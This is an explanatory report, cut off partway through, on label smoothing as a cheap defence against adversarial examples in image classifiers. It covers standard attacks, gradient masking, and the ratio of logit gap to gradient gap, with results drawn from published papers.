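# Label smoothing and virtual adversarial training as defences against small input changes

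## Sensitivity to small input changes and how it is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known examples are images, where the change can be too faint for a person to see and the model may still report high confidence in its wrong answer. Label smoothing and virtual adversarial training (VAT) make a neural network less sensitive to small input changes and need little extra computation. Researchers have proposed both as protection against adversarial examples. Label smoothing replaces the all-or-nothing training label with a softer one. VAT adds a penalty on how much the network's output changes under the most damaging small perturbation. How much protection either gives depends heavily on the test used, since many defences have resisted one attack and failed against the next.

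### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A classifier for K classes takes an input x (for an image, a long list of pixel values between 0 and 1) and computes K raw scores, z₁ to z_K. These scores are the logits, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and −1, the probabilities come out at about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035.

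Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −Σ q_k log p_k, where q is the target distribution over classes. An ordinary label puts q = 1 on the true class y and 0 on all the others, so the loss reduces to −log p_y. In the example, the loss is 0.349 if the first class is the true one.

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but multiplying every logit by a constant changes them. If the three logits double to 4, 2 and −2, the first probability rises to 0.879 and the loss falls to 0.129, although the classifier still makes the same decision on every input. A network can therefore become more or less confident while getting the same inputs right.

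This matters because most attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the loss fastest. For cross-entropy with an ordinary label, the formula given by Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, rearranges to

∇ₓ loss = −Σ p_i (∇ₓ z_y − ∇ₓ z_i), summed over all wrong classes i.

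Each term is the difference between the input gradients of two logits, weighted by the probability of the wrong class. When the network puts nearly all its probability on the true class, every weight is close to zero, so the loss gradient is also close to zero, even if the logits change steeply with the input.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing adversarial examples in image classifiers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that deep networks are too linear, whereas an early suspicion was that they are too irregular. A linear model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude m, an attacker who moves every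 input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn. This shift grows with n even though no value changes by more than ε, and even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Random noise of the same size shifts the output far less because its contributions mostly cancel.

Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel's value by up to 0.25 in images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

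Researchers define a "small" change by choosing a norm to measure it and a perturbation budget ε that it may not exceed. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, so an L∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel by up to ε. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, the square root of the summed squares, so an L2 budget permits a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to many. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, the common budgets are 8/255 in L∞ (eight of the 255 brightness steps) and 0.5 in L2. MNIST tests usually allow 0.3 in L∞, and tests on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, often allow 4/255.

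These budgets are not interchangeable. A change of 8/255 to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without its norm and ε. Carlini and Wagner concede that neither norm matches human perception exactly. The budgets are conventions that allow comparison.

### The standard attacks

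In a white-box attack the attacker has the network's architecture and weights, and can compute gradients. The cheapest such attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes the loss gradient once and moves every input value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

For a purely linear two-class model this is the worst possible L∞ perturbation. For a deep network it is a quick guess.

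Projected gradient descent (PGD) refines the guess by taking many smaller signed steps. It usually starts from a random point within the budget, recomputes the gradient after each step, and pulls the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This somewhat overstated the strength of PGD as people usually ran it. Croce and Hein later traced overestimates of robustness to its fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy.

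Carlini and Wagner found that cross-entropy is a poor objective for an attacker. In their tests, its gradient averaged about 2⁻²⁰ around a correctly classified image and grew to about one half near the closest adversarial example. They instead used a margin loss, computed directly from the logits. This loss is the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, so it is positive when the network makes a mistake. Carlini and Wagner used a version that targets a chosen wrong class to search for the smallest successful change. Its confidence parameter κ keeps the search going until the chosen class's logit exceeds all others by κ. Later authors often use the margin loss in PGD and label the result "CW".

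AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled, combines four attacks and needs no tuning:

- a version of PGD on cross-entropy that sets its own step size;
- the same algorithm on a margin loss divided by a difference of logits, so that multiplying all logits by a constant has no effect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and relies on random search and the network's output scores.

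An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran all four on 49 published models without random components. For all but one model, they measured a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points.

A transfer attack needs no access to the target's gradients. The attacker makes adversarial examples on a different network and tries them on the target, which often works because networks trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. This is a weaker test than an attack that uses the target's own gradients, so good results against transfer attacks alone don't show that a defence would withstand the stronger attack. Mądry and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained on adversarial examples and attacked it with seven-step PGD at 8/255. Accuracy fell from 87.3% to 50.0% when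 the attack used the network's own gradients, to 64.2% when the examples came from an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% when they came from an ordinarily trained network.

### Robust accuracy and gradient masking

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. It is an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack within that budget, since a better attack may find adversarial examples that the first one missed. With a budget of 8/255, the network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, and Croce and Hein lowered this to 44.04% with AutoAttack. The last two figures are close, as one would hope for a defence that does more than hinder weaker attacks.

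The tests have hardly changed since. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results under FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, a Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack, with a default budget of 8/255. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) tabulated 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack. Their robust accuracy at 8/255 averaged 53.44%, and the best model reached 75.28%. On unaltered images, that model reached 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

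Robust accuracy can also be badly wrong because of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients do not lead an attacker to adversarial examples that exist within the budget. Gradient attacks then fail, although the network is no safer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single leading conference and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. With attacks designed to get around it, they defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

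Very large logits can mask gradients unintentionally, because they push the true-class probability so close to 1 that the computed loss gradient rounds to zero. Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 model that classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell only to 79.67% under PGD with automatic step sizes, which followed the cross-entropy gradient, but to 40.22% under AutoAttack. In a separate run, dividing the logits by a constant before attacking made ordinary PGD effective again, although the division changes none of the model's decisions. Label smoothing directly affects how confident a network becomes, so a cross-entropy attack alone is a poor way to evaluate it as a defence.

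AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) studied a CIFAR-10 defence that adds random transformations to the input and merges predictions from several layers. The defence kept 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, but only about 11% under an attack that averaged over the randomness and bypassed the merging step. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test. A low score is enough to show that a defence is not robust, but a defence with a high score may still fail against an attack designed for it. The checks that expose masking are covered with the tests of label-smoothed networks.

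### The ratio of logit gap to gradient gap

Attacks measure how often a network fails but reveal little about why. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple estimate that helps explain these failures and is useful throughout this report.

Let y be the true class and j some other class. The logit gap is z_y − z_j, and the network prefers y to j as long as it is positive. Write g for the difference between the two logits' input gradients, ∇ₓ z_y − ∇ₓ z_j. If the logits behave linearly near x, a perturbation δ changes the logit gap to

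(z_y − z_j) + δ · g

The attacker wants this below zero and may change each input value by at most ε. The best choice is to move every value by the full ε against the sign of the matching entry of g. The gap then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g, which is the L1 norm ‖g‖₁, here called the gradient gap. The decision flips once that fall exceeds the logit gap, so the smallest sufficient L∞ change is roughly

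ε ≈ (z_y − z_j) / ‖g‖₁

For an L2 budget the same argument holds with the L2 norm of g in the denominator.

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat a logit of 5 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", so the logit gap is 3. If the 3,072 entries of g average 0.05 in absolute value, the gradient gap is 153.6, and the estimate is 3/153.6 ≈ 0.0195, or about 5/255. An attacker who can change each input value by up to 8/255 could shift the logit gap by about 4.8, which is more than enough to close it. Now suppose "truck" has a logit of 0, so its logit gap is 5, but the entries of its g average 0.12 in absolute value. Its gradient gap is about 369, and the estimate drops to 0.0136, or about 3.5/255. The estimated change needed to make the network predict "truck" is therefore smaller than for "dog", even though the network gives "truck" a much lower probability. For this reason, the estimate for an image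 is the smallest ratio over all wrong classes.

Shafahi and colleagues checked the estimate on four networks, two of them trained on adversarial examples. They predicted robust accuracy by counting the images whose ratio exceeded the budget, then compared it with the accuracy they measured under FGSM, which they ran on both the logits and cross-entropy.

| Network and L∞ budget | Predicted | FGSM on logits | FGSM on cross-entropy |
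|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 8/255 | 0.0% | 10.64% | 13.33% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, 8/255 | 54.97% | 55.57% | 56.22% |
| MNIST, ordinary training, 0.3 | 0.0% | 0.23% | 7.05% |
| MNIST, adversarial training, 0.3 | 56.73% | 95.41% | 95.25% |

For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the predicted accuracy of 54.97% is within a point of the 55.57% measured on the logits. This is impressive for an estimate that takes one division per class, but matching totals do not prove that it identified the right images. FGSM also relies on the same linear assumption as the estimate, so both can be wrong together. Under 20-step PGD, the network's accuracy is only 45.8%, about nine points below the prediction, so the ratio does not guarantee that an image is safe from smaller perturbations.

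The estimate fails on the adversarially trained MNIST network, predicting 56.73% when the measured figure is 95.41%. A weak attack cannot account for a gap that large, because Mądry and colleagues' own MNIST network of this kind kept 89.3% accuracy under 100-step PGD from 20 random starts. The size of the budget is a more likely cause. A change of 0.3 covers almost a third of a pixel's range, and slopes measured at the original image may not hold that far away. Mądry and colleagues likewise found that the loss was close enough to linear for FGSM to find roughly what PGD finds only at smaller budgets.

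Studies disagree somewhat about how linearly networks behave along an attack path. Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from an image to a nearby adversarial example and found that the target class's logit changed almost linearly, with correlations above 0.9. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divides such lines into stretches on which the network is exactly linear, and reports markedly more breaks in the FGSM direction than in random ones, which is evidence against the linear explanation. Both findings can be true, since a line may cross many breaks with only a small change in slope at each. Together they suggest using the ratio to explain why a training method helped or failed, and using attacks to measure robust accuracy itself.

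This explanation implies that flattening a network's gradients does not always make it more robust. In the cat and dog example, if training halves the gradient gap to 76.8 and leaves the logit gap at 3, the required change doubles to about 10/255, outside the attacker's budget. If the logit gap also halves, as it does when all logits are halved, the required change is back at 5/255 and the network is no more robust than before. Smaller gradients help only if the logit gap shrinks by a smaller factor than the gradient gap. Shafahi and colleagues found that training on adversarial examples shrinks both gaps, but shrinks the gradient gap far more.

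### The cost of adversarial training

Those networks came from adversarial training, the defence with which every less computationally demanding method has to be compared. Each training step searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, usually with PGD, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed input. Reducing the computation spent on this search is risky. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples at large budgets overfitted to that attack and were not robust to PGD.

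Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. Shafahi and colleagues calculate that 80,000 training steps with seven-step PGD take as much computation as 640,000 ordinary ones, and they put the general overhead of training against strong attacks at 10 to 100 times. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, still list time efficiency among the method's main open problems. A regulariser is an addition to training, often an extra term in the loss, that discourages an unwanted property such as overconfidence or a steep response to the input. If a regulariser could shrink the gradient gap faster than the logit gap while adding little computation, it would offer some of the benefit of adversarial training.

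## Training with label smoothing and what it does to gradients

Label smoothing is about as cheap as a regulariser can be, because it changes only the target in the cross-entropy loss. It takes a share α, the smoothing factor, away from the true class and spreads it evenly over all K classes, including the true one:

q_y = 1 − α + α/K for the true class y

q_i = α/K for every other class i

With ten classes and α = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. At α = 0 the target is the ordinary label, and at α = 1 every class has the same target, so the label carries no information. Label smoothing adds no forward or backward passes to training.

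Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), which also presented the Inception-v3 image classifier. They saw two problems with ordinary labels. First, the loss −log p_y reaches zero only when the true-class logit is infinitely far above the rest, so training keeps widening the gap. A network that learns to give full probability to every training label may overfit. Second, a very confident network adapts slowly, because the derivative of the loss with respect to any logit never exceeds 1 in size, however far apart the logits are.

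Label smoothing is equivalent to training on the average outcome of a kind of label noise. With probability α, this noise replaces the true label with a class drawn at random. That class can be the true one, which explains the extra α/K in q_y.

On ImageNet, label smoothing with α = 0.1 reduced the share of images the network misclassified from 23.1% to 22.8%. The share whose true class was not among the five highest-scoring classes fell from 6.3% to 6.1%. Szegedy and colleagues wanted better accuracy on new images, and their smoothing experiments did not involve adversarial examples.

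### A cheaper substitute for defensive distillation

Label smoothing became a candidate defence by way of defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed. Distillation normally means training a small network on the outputs of a large one. The defensive version uses two networks of the same design and a temperature T, a constant that divides the logits before the softmax:

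1. Train the first network with a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record its output probabilities.
3. Train the second network on those probabilities as labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set T back to 1 and use the second network.

Papernot and colleagues aimed to make the network's output change less when its input changes slightly. They reported that the right settings reduced this sensitivity by a factor of 10³⁰. Their own attack, which alters a small number of pixels, succeeded in 95.89% of attempts against an ordinary MNIST network and 0.45% against a distilled one. On CIFAR-10 the success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%.

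Distillation requires an extra training run to produce its soft labels. In a 2016 book chapter, David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow replaced them with labels from the smoothing formula, and Shafahi and colleagues credit them with first observing that label smoothing can make a network more robust. In *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) describe avoiding the extra network as label smoothing's advantage over distillation. According to Papernot and colleagues, Warde-Farley and Goodfellow found only partial resistance to FGSM. Papernot's group suggested that smoothing alone might stop simple attacks that need little computation, but not stronger iterative ones.

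*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) broke defensive distillation and traced its earlier success to the size of the logits. A network trained with its logits divided by a temperature T of 100 can lower its loss by making them about 100 times larger, and they stay that large when T returns to 1. In the paper's MNIST networks, the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it. The large logits interfered with how the original attack chose pixels and made the gradients of the softmax output vanish.

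Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again before computing gradients and made two smaller changes to the attack. The modified attack made the distilled network output the chosen wrong class in 96.4% of attempts, altering about 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded in 86% of attempts and needed to alter about 45 pixels. They acknowledge that this comparison is somewhat unfair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but the results show no sign that distillation had made the network safer.

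Label smoothing has the opposite effect on the logits to distillation. It doesn't use a temperature that is removed after training, and its softened target favours small logits over large ones. The attack on distillation therefore does not carry over directly, and whether smoothing works as a defence depends on how it changes the logits and their slopes.

### The logit gap that minimises the loss

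Cross-entropy with the smoothed target is −Σ q_k log p_k. The softmax makes the difference between two log-probabilities equal to the difference between the two logits: log p_y − log p_i = z_y − z_i. With that substitution, the loss splits into two parts, as Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, show:

smoothed loss = −log p_y + (α/K) · Σ (z_y − z_i), summed over all wrong classes i

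The first part is the ordinary loss, which falls as the logit gaps grow. The second part rises in proportion to the gaps, so the total loss is lowest when they are neither very small nor very large.

To find it, differentiate the loss with respect to one gap, z_y − z_i. The second part contributes α/K and the first contributes −p_i, so the derivative is α/K − p_i. It is zero when p_i = α/K, which means that the network's output matches the smoothed target exactly. The gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so at the optimum

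z_y − z_i = ln(q_y / q_i) = ln(1 + K(1 − α)/α)

For ten classes, the optimal gap is ln 91 ≈ 4.51 at α = 0.1 and ln 2.11 ≈ 0.75 at α = 0.9. An ordinary label has no such optimum, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. With α = 0.1 and all nine gaps equal, the smoothed loss is 0.98 at a gap of 2, 0.50 at 4.51 and 0.90 at 10. The ordinary loss at the same gaps is 0.80, 0.09 and 0.0004.

Fu and colleagues trained a series of CIFAR-10 networks with different smoothing factors and recorded the approximate range of their logits. The ranges agree well with the formula:

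| α | Target for the true class | Target for each other class | Optimal logit gap | Measured logit range | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | unbounded | −5.00 to 15 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 4.51 | −0.55 to 4.5 | 5.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 3.19 | −0.40 to 3.0 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 2.40 | −0.30 to 2.2 | 2.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 1.67 | −0.20 to 1.6 | 1.80 |
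| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.75 | −0.08 to 0.7 | 0.78 |

The measured widths are slightly larger than the optimal gaps, as expected for a range that covers many images. If the ten logits average zero, the optimal logits at α = 0.9 are 0.67 for the true class and −0.07 for the others, also close to the measured limits of 0.7 and −0.08.

Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, found the same compression. They spread their smoothing share s over the wrong classes only, so s corresponds to α = sK/(K − 1). For their CIFAR-10 network with s = 0.75, α ≈ 0.83 and the formula gives a gap of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. They measured a logit range of about 1.2, compared with 20 for a network without smoothing. The smoothed network's logits also formed two distinct clusters, so its scores varied little from one image to the next.

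The same rewriting works for other ways of softening a label. Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, proved that training with a share of the label moved to any mixture of classes is equivalent to using ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty on logit differences. Standard smoothing penalises the gap between the true class's logit and the average of the others. One of their variants gives the whole share to the class with the lowest logit, and another gives it to the runner-up. The formula alone does not establish their argument that a less confident network is less vulnerable, because the runner-up variant directly penalises the gap that an attacker usually finds easiest to close. Every version of label smoothing reduces the logit gap, so it can help only if the gradient gap falls by a larger factor.

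### Three different gradients

A claim that label smoothing "reduces gradients" can refer to three quantities, which behave differently.

Training adjusts the network using the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits, which Szegedy and colleagues give as p_i − q_i for each class. With an ordinary label, the true-class derivative approaches zero as the network becomes more confident but never changes sign, so each step still pushes the true-class logit up. With smoothing, it reaches zero at the optimal gap between the true-class logit and the others, and changes sign if the gap grows further. Suppose there are ten classes, α = 0.1, and the true-class logit exceeds every other by 10, which gives the true class a probability of 0.9996. With an ordinary label, the derivative for the true class is −0.0004, which pushes the logit up slightly. With the smoothed label, it is 0.9996 − 0.91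 ≈ 0.09, which pushes the logit down much more strongly. These derivatives are taken with respect to the logits rather than the pixels, so a small value is not evidence that a network resists attack.

The gradient of the logits with respect to the input, ∇ₓ z_i, determines how easily a small input change can alter the decision. The smoothed loss does not constrain this gradient because it depends only on the values of the logits at the training images.

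Smoothing nevertheless tends to reduce these slopes indirectly. Suppose a photograph of a cat has a logit gap of 15 in favour of "cat", and a photograph of a dog has a gap of 15 in favour of "dog". Along any path between the two images, the difference between the logits must change by 30. If smoothing reduces both gaps to 4.5, the difference needs to change by only 9, so the average slope falls to less than a third. But the slope can still be very steep right beside one of the images, where an attacker could use a small input change to flip the prediction.

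The gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the input weights the slopes by the wrong-class probabilities, so it also depends on the network's confidence. An attacker normally uses cross-entropy with the ordinary label, whatever labels the network trained on. If an ordinary ten-class network has a logit gap of 15 between the correct class and every wrong class, the nine weights add up to about 0.0000028. At the smoothed optimum they add up to 0.09 for α = 0.1 and 0.81 for α = 0.9.

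So smoothing usually makes the attacker's gradient larger at a correctly classified image, even when the logit slopes shrink. If the slopes shrink in proportion to the logit gap, reducing the gap from 15 to 4.51 makes the gradient roughly 10,000 times larger. FGSM and PGD use only the signs of the gradient's entries, so a larger gradient does not lengthen their steps, but it does keep rounding errors from swamping the gradient. Extreme confidence at the starting image is therefore an unlikely reason for a cross-entropy attack to fail on a smoothed network.

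Label smoothing also changes the direction of the attacker's gradient. In an ordinary network, a runner-up class whose logit is 3 above the next class's has about 20 times as much weight in the gradient, so the gradient points mostly towards the runner-up. In a smoothed network, the wrong classes have almost equal probabilities. The attack then follows an average over all nine wrong classes, which mainly lowers the true-class logit and need not lead to the nearest decision boundary. Fu and colleagues draw a one-dimensional example in which descending the true-class logit leads away from an adversarial example on the other side of the image. This is only an illustration, but it gives a good reason to attack each wrong class separately when testing a smoothed network.

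The result of such a test can also depend on which labels the attack uses. If the code reuses the smoothed training loss, the gradient with respect to the input is Σ (p_i − q_i) ∇ₓ z_i, where p_i are the predicted probabilities, q_i the smoothed targets and z_i the logits. When the prediction matches the target, every p_i − q_i is zero, so the gradient is zero however steeply the logits change with the input. The loss rises whether the network becomes more or less confident than the target, so an attack that maximises it may make the network more confident in the right answer. Using the ordinary one-hot label in the attack avoids both problems.

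### Dividing all logits by a constant

A network's logit gradients are easy to shrink without making it any safer. Dividing all the logits of an ordinary network by 20 shrinks their input gradients by 95%, but it shrinks the gaps between the logits by the same factor. This leaves the ratio of gaps to gradients and all the network's decisions unchanged, so every adversarial example that worked before still works.

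At α = 0.9, the logit range of Fu and colleagues' networks was about 26 times narrower than at α = 0. Rescaling an ordinary network's logits to the same range would also make its gradient gap about 26 times smaller. Smoothing has therefore made the network more robust only to the extent that the gradient gap shrinks by more than a factor of 26.

Rescaling the logits does change the attacker's cross-entropy gradient. In the model that Croce and Hein rescaled, almost every entry of that gradient was zero until they divided the logits. Defensive distillation in effect multiplies the logits, which hides adversarial examples from attacks that rely on the softmax output. An evaluator who looks only at the size of a gradient could therefore overestimate or underestimate the model's robustness.

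Label smoothing pulls the gaps of different images towards one value, though, whereas dividing by a constant would keep their ratios the same. The network has to learn a different function to do this, and that function might be flatter or steeper relative to its gaps. The loss does not determine which, so it has to be measured.

### Measurements on MNIST with and without noise

Shafahi and colleagues used MNIST test images to compare the distributions of the logit gap, the gradient gap and their ratio, along with the cosine of the angle between the input gradients of different logits. The smoothed networks used α = 0.75, for which the optimal logit gap is about 1.47.

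Label smoothing alone shrank the gradient gap, but it also shrank the logit gap so much that the ratio between them was slightly worse than after ordinary training. Consistent with this, 40-step PGD reduced accuracy to zero on all of the study's MNIST networks trained with smoothing alone. On this evidence, label smoothing by itself behaves much like dividing the logits by a constant.

Adding Gaussian noise to the training images, an independent random amount for each pixel, changed the result. The noise had a standard deviation σ of 0.5, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. With ordinary labels, the noise widened the logit gap and slightly reduced the gradient gap, so the ratio rose a little. Noise and label smoothing together reduced the gradient gap much more than the logit gap, so the ratio rose sharply.

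Shafahi and colleagues explain this by saying that smoothing constrains the network only at images that look like training data, whereas adversarial examples lie just beside them. Noise extends the constraint to that neighbourhood. A short calculation supports this and also suggests why neither ingredient does much alone. Treat all wrong classes as one, so that there is a single gap whose input gradient has L2 length s, and assume that the logits are linear near the image. Averaged over the noise, the training loss is then approximately

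loss without noise + ½ · σ² · p_y(1 − p_y) · s²

The extra term penalises steep slopes, but only in proportion to p_y(1 − p_y). With an ordinary label, training can reduce the penalty by making the network more confident, because the factor is only about 0.000003 at a logit gap of 15. This fits the observation that noise alone mostly widened the gap. With smoothing, the target holds p_y in place, so the factor stays near 0.08 at α = 0.1 and 0.15 at α = 0.9, and training can reduce the penalty only by flattening the slope. The approximation assumes small noise, but noise of 0.5 is half the pixel range, so the approximation explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

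The gradient gap shrank because the input gradients of the individual logits became shorter and pointed in more similar directions. Both effects grew with α. Similar directions can help because the attacker must lower one logit relative to another. If a pixel change that lowers the score for "3" also lowers the score for "8", their order changes less easily. Two gradients of length 1 at right angles differ by a vector of length 1.41, but at an angle of 30 degrees the difference is only 0.52.

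The fall in the gradient gap is stronger evidence than a high cosine between the logits' gradients. Adding the same function of the input to all ten logits can align their gradients almost perfectly without changing any probability or decision.

Shafahi and colleagues also tried logit squeezing, which adds a penalty on the overall size of the logits to the loss. Like smoothing, it made robustness worse without noise. With noise, it didn't align the gradients as smoothing did, but it shortened them while widening the logit gap. They thought this made squeezing slightly better than smoothing.

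Less noise gave a larger ratio and better results against FGSM, while more noise worked better against iterative attacks and attacks with a random start. On MNIST, the networks were more robust when σ was larger than the attacker's budget. These results are another reason to be cautious about the ratio. Training that flattens only a small patch around each image will raise the ratio and stop a single gradient step, but an attack that first moves out of the patch can still reach the steep region beyond it.

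### Choosing the smoothing factor

Smoothing used to improve accuracy is usually close to the original 0.1, but claims about robustness rest on far stronger smoothing. Shafahi and colleagues tried values from 0.2 to 0.95, and their main CIFAR-10 results use 0.8 and 0.95. Fu and colleagues settled on 0.9. A finding from one regime may not hold in the other, because the logit gap differs by a factor of six or more between the two ends of the range.

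The optimal gap depends on the number of classes as much as on α. At α = 0.9 it is 0.75 for ten classes, 2.49 for 100 and 4.72 for 1,000. An ImageNet network with α = 0.9 is therefore trained towards about the same gap as a CIFAR-10 network with α = 0.1. Anyone carrying a setting over to a new dataset should match the gap and then find the α that produces it.

Very strong smoothing leaves little room for the loss to fall during training. With ten classes, a network that gives every class a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.303. Training can lower this to 0.500 at best when α = 0.1, but only to 2.266 when α = 0.9, a drop of 0.037. The CIFAR-10 network that Fu and colleagues trained at α = 0.9 still classified 94.74% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.44% for the same design without smoothing. Shafahi and colleagues also found that training rarely broke down with large α, while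 heavy logit squeezing often led to poor accuracy.

How a researcher picks α can bias the result. Fu and colleagues trained networks with a range of smoothing factors and attacked each with 20-step PGD. Robust accuracy became substantial above α = 0.3, peaked at 0.9 and then fell, so they chose 0.9. This was sensible because they were investigating whether the protection was real, and 0.9 gave the strongest apparent protection. The same procedure is risky for someone building a defence, because it selects the setting on which one attack performs worst, and that may be the setting that best hides adversarial examples. It is safer to choose α using a varied set of attacks, including at least one that uses no gradients, and then to report results on images that were not used to choose it.

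### Effects on confidence and on privacy

Label smoothing changes the network's probabilities, which matters to any system that uses them for more than picking the top class. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. According to *Learning with Retrospection* (2020), Müller, Kornblith and Hinton found in 2019 that label smoothing improves calibration. This improvement cannot extend to the values of α used for robustness. With ten classes and α = 0.9, the target for the true class is 0.19, so a network that is right about 95% of the time will have a confidence of around 19%. Multiplying its logits by a constant after training can correct the average confidence and, by the rescaling argument, does not change its robustness.

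Smoothing can also make a network a worse teacher for distillation. A teacher's outputs are useful because they show which classes resemble each other, such as when a particular 7 looks a little like a 1. *Learning with Retrospection* criticises label smoothing for ignoring these similarities, since every wrong class gets the same target. A teacher that matched the smoothed targets exactly would pass on only what the smoothing formula already provides. Real networks do not match the targets exactly, so some of the information about similarities survives.

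A similar problem arises for systems that refer an image to a person when the top probability is low. These systems work only if mistakes tend to have lower confidence than correct answers. Smoothing trains the model towards the same confidence on every training image, and at α = 0.9 with ten classes that confidence is only 0.09 above the 0.1 of a uniform guess. An operator who adds smoothing should at least reset the rejection threshold and check that mistakes still tend to have lower confidence than correct answers.

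Label smoothing may also benefit privacy. In a model inversion attack, someone tries to reconstruct the input, or features of the training data, from information a network exposes. *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose first layers run on a user's device and whose remaining layers run on a server. An attacker who sees the intermediate values sent to the server can train a second network to turn them back into the image. The paper uses a smoothing share of 0.3, spread over the wrong classes only, which corresponds to α ≈ 0.33 for ten classes. Smoothing drew the intermediate values of each class closer together in the deeper layers, so they held less detail about the individual image and reconstruction became harder. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images did not fall, and in one of the networks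 it rose from 91.50% to 91.85%.

The benefit depends on where the operator splits the network. Smoothing changed the intermediate values in the early layers too little to prevent accurate reconstruction. In a residual network, whose shortcut connections carry detail forward, this held up to the 48th block. Liu and colleagues also study only the recovery of individual inputs. Other inversion attacks try to recover what a typical member of a class looks like, such as the face of a person the network can recognise, and tighter clusters may not hinder those attacks.

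## Testing a label-smoothed network under attack

In early tests, label smoothing appeared to defend networks with very little extra computation. Summers and Dinneen attacked CIFAR-10 networks with an L∞ budget of 0.03, slightly less than 8/255. Under FGSM, an ordinary network was 6.1% accurate, while one trained with α ≈ 0.01, which left the true class's target at 0.99, was 38.3% accurate. Accuracy under PGD rose more gradually as they strengthened the smoothing. In their main comparison, the smoothed network was 41.7% accurate under ten-step PGD, not far below the 46.1% of an adversarially trained network that took roughly ten times as long to train. On unaltered images, the smoothed network scored 86.9%, about 11 points more than the adversarially trained one.

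Goibert and Dohmatob tested four ways of distributing the smoothing share. Besides standard smoothing and the versions that favour the lowest-scoring class or the runner-up, they tried "Boltzmann" smoothing, which spreads the share over all wrong classes but gives more to those with low logits. They attacked networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Their attacks were:

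- FGSM;
- BIM, which repeats small FGSM steps from the original image;
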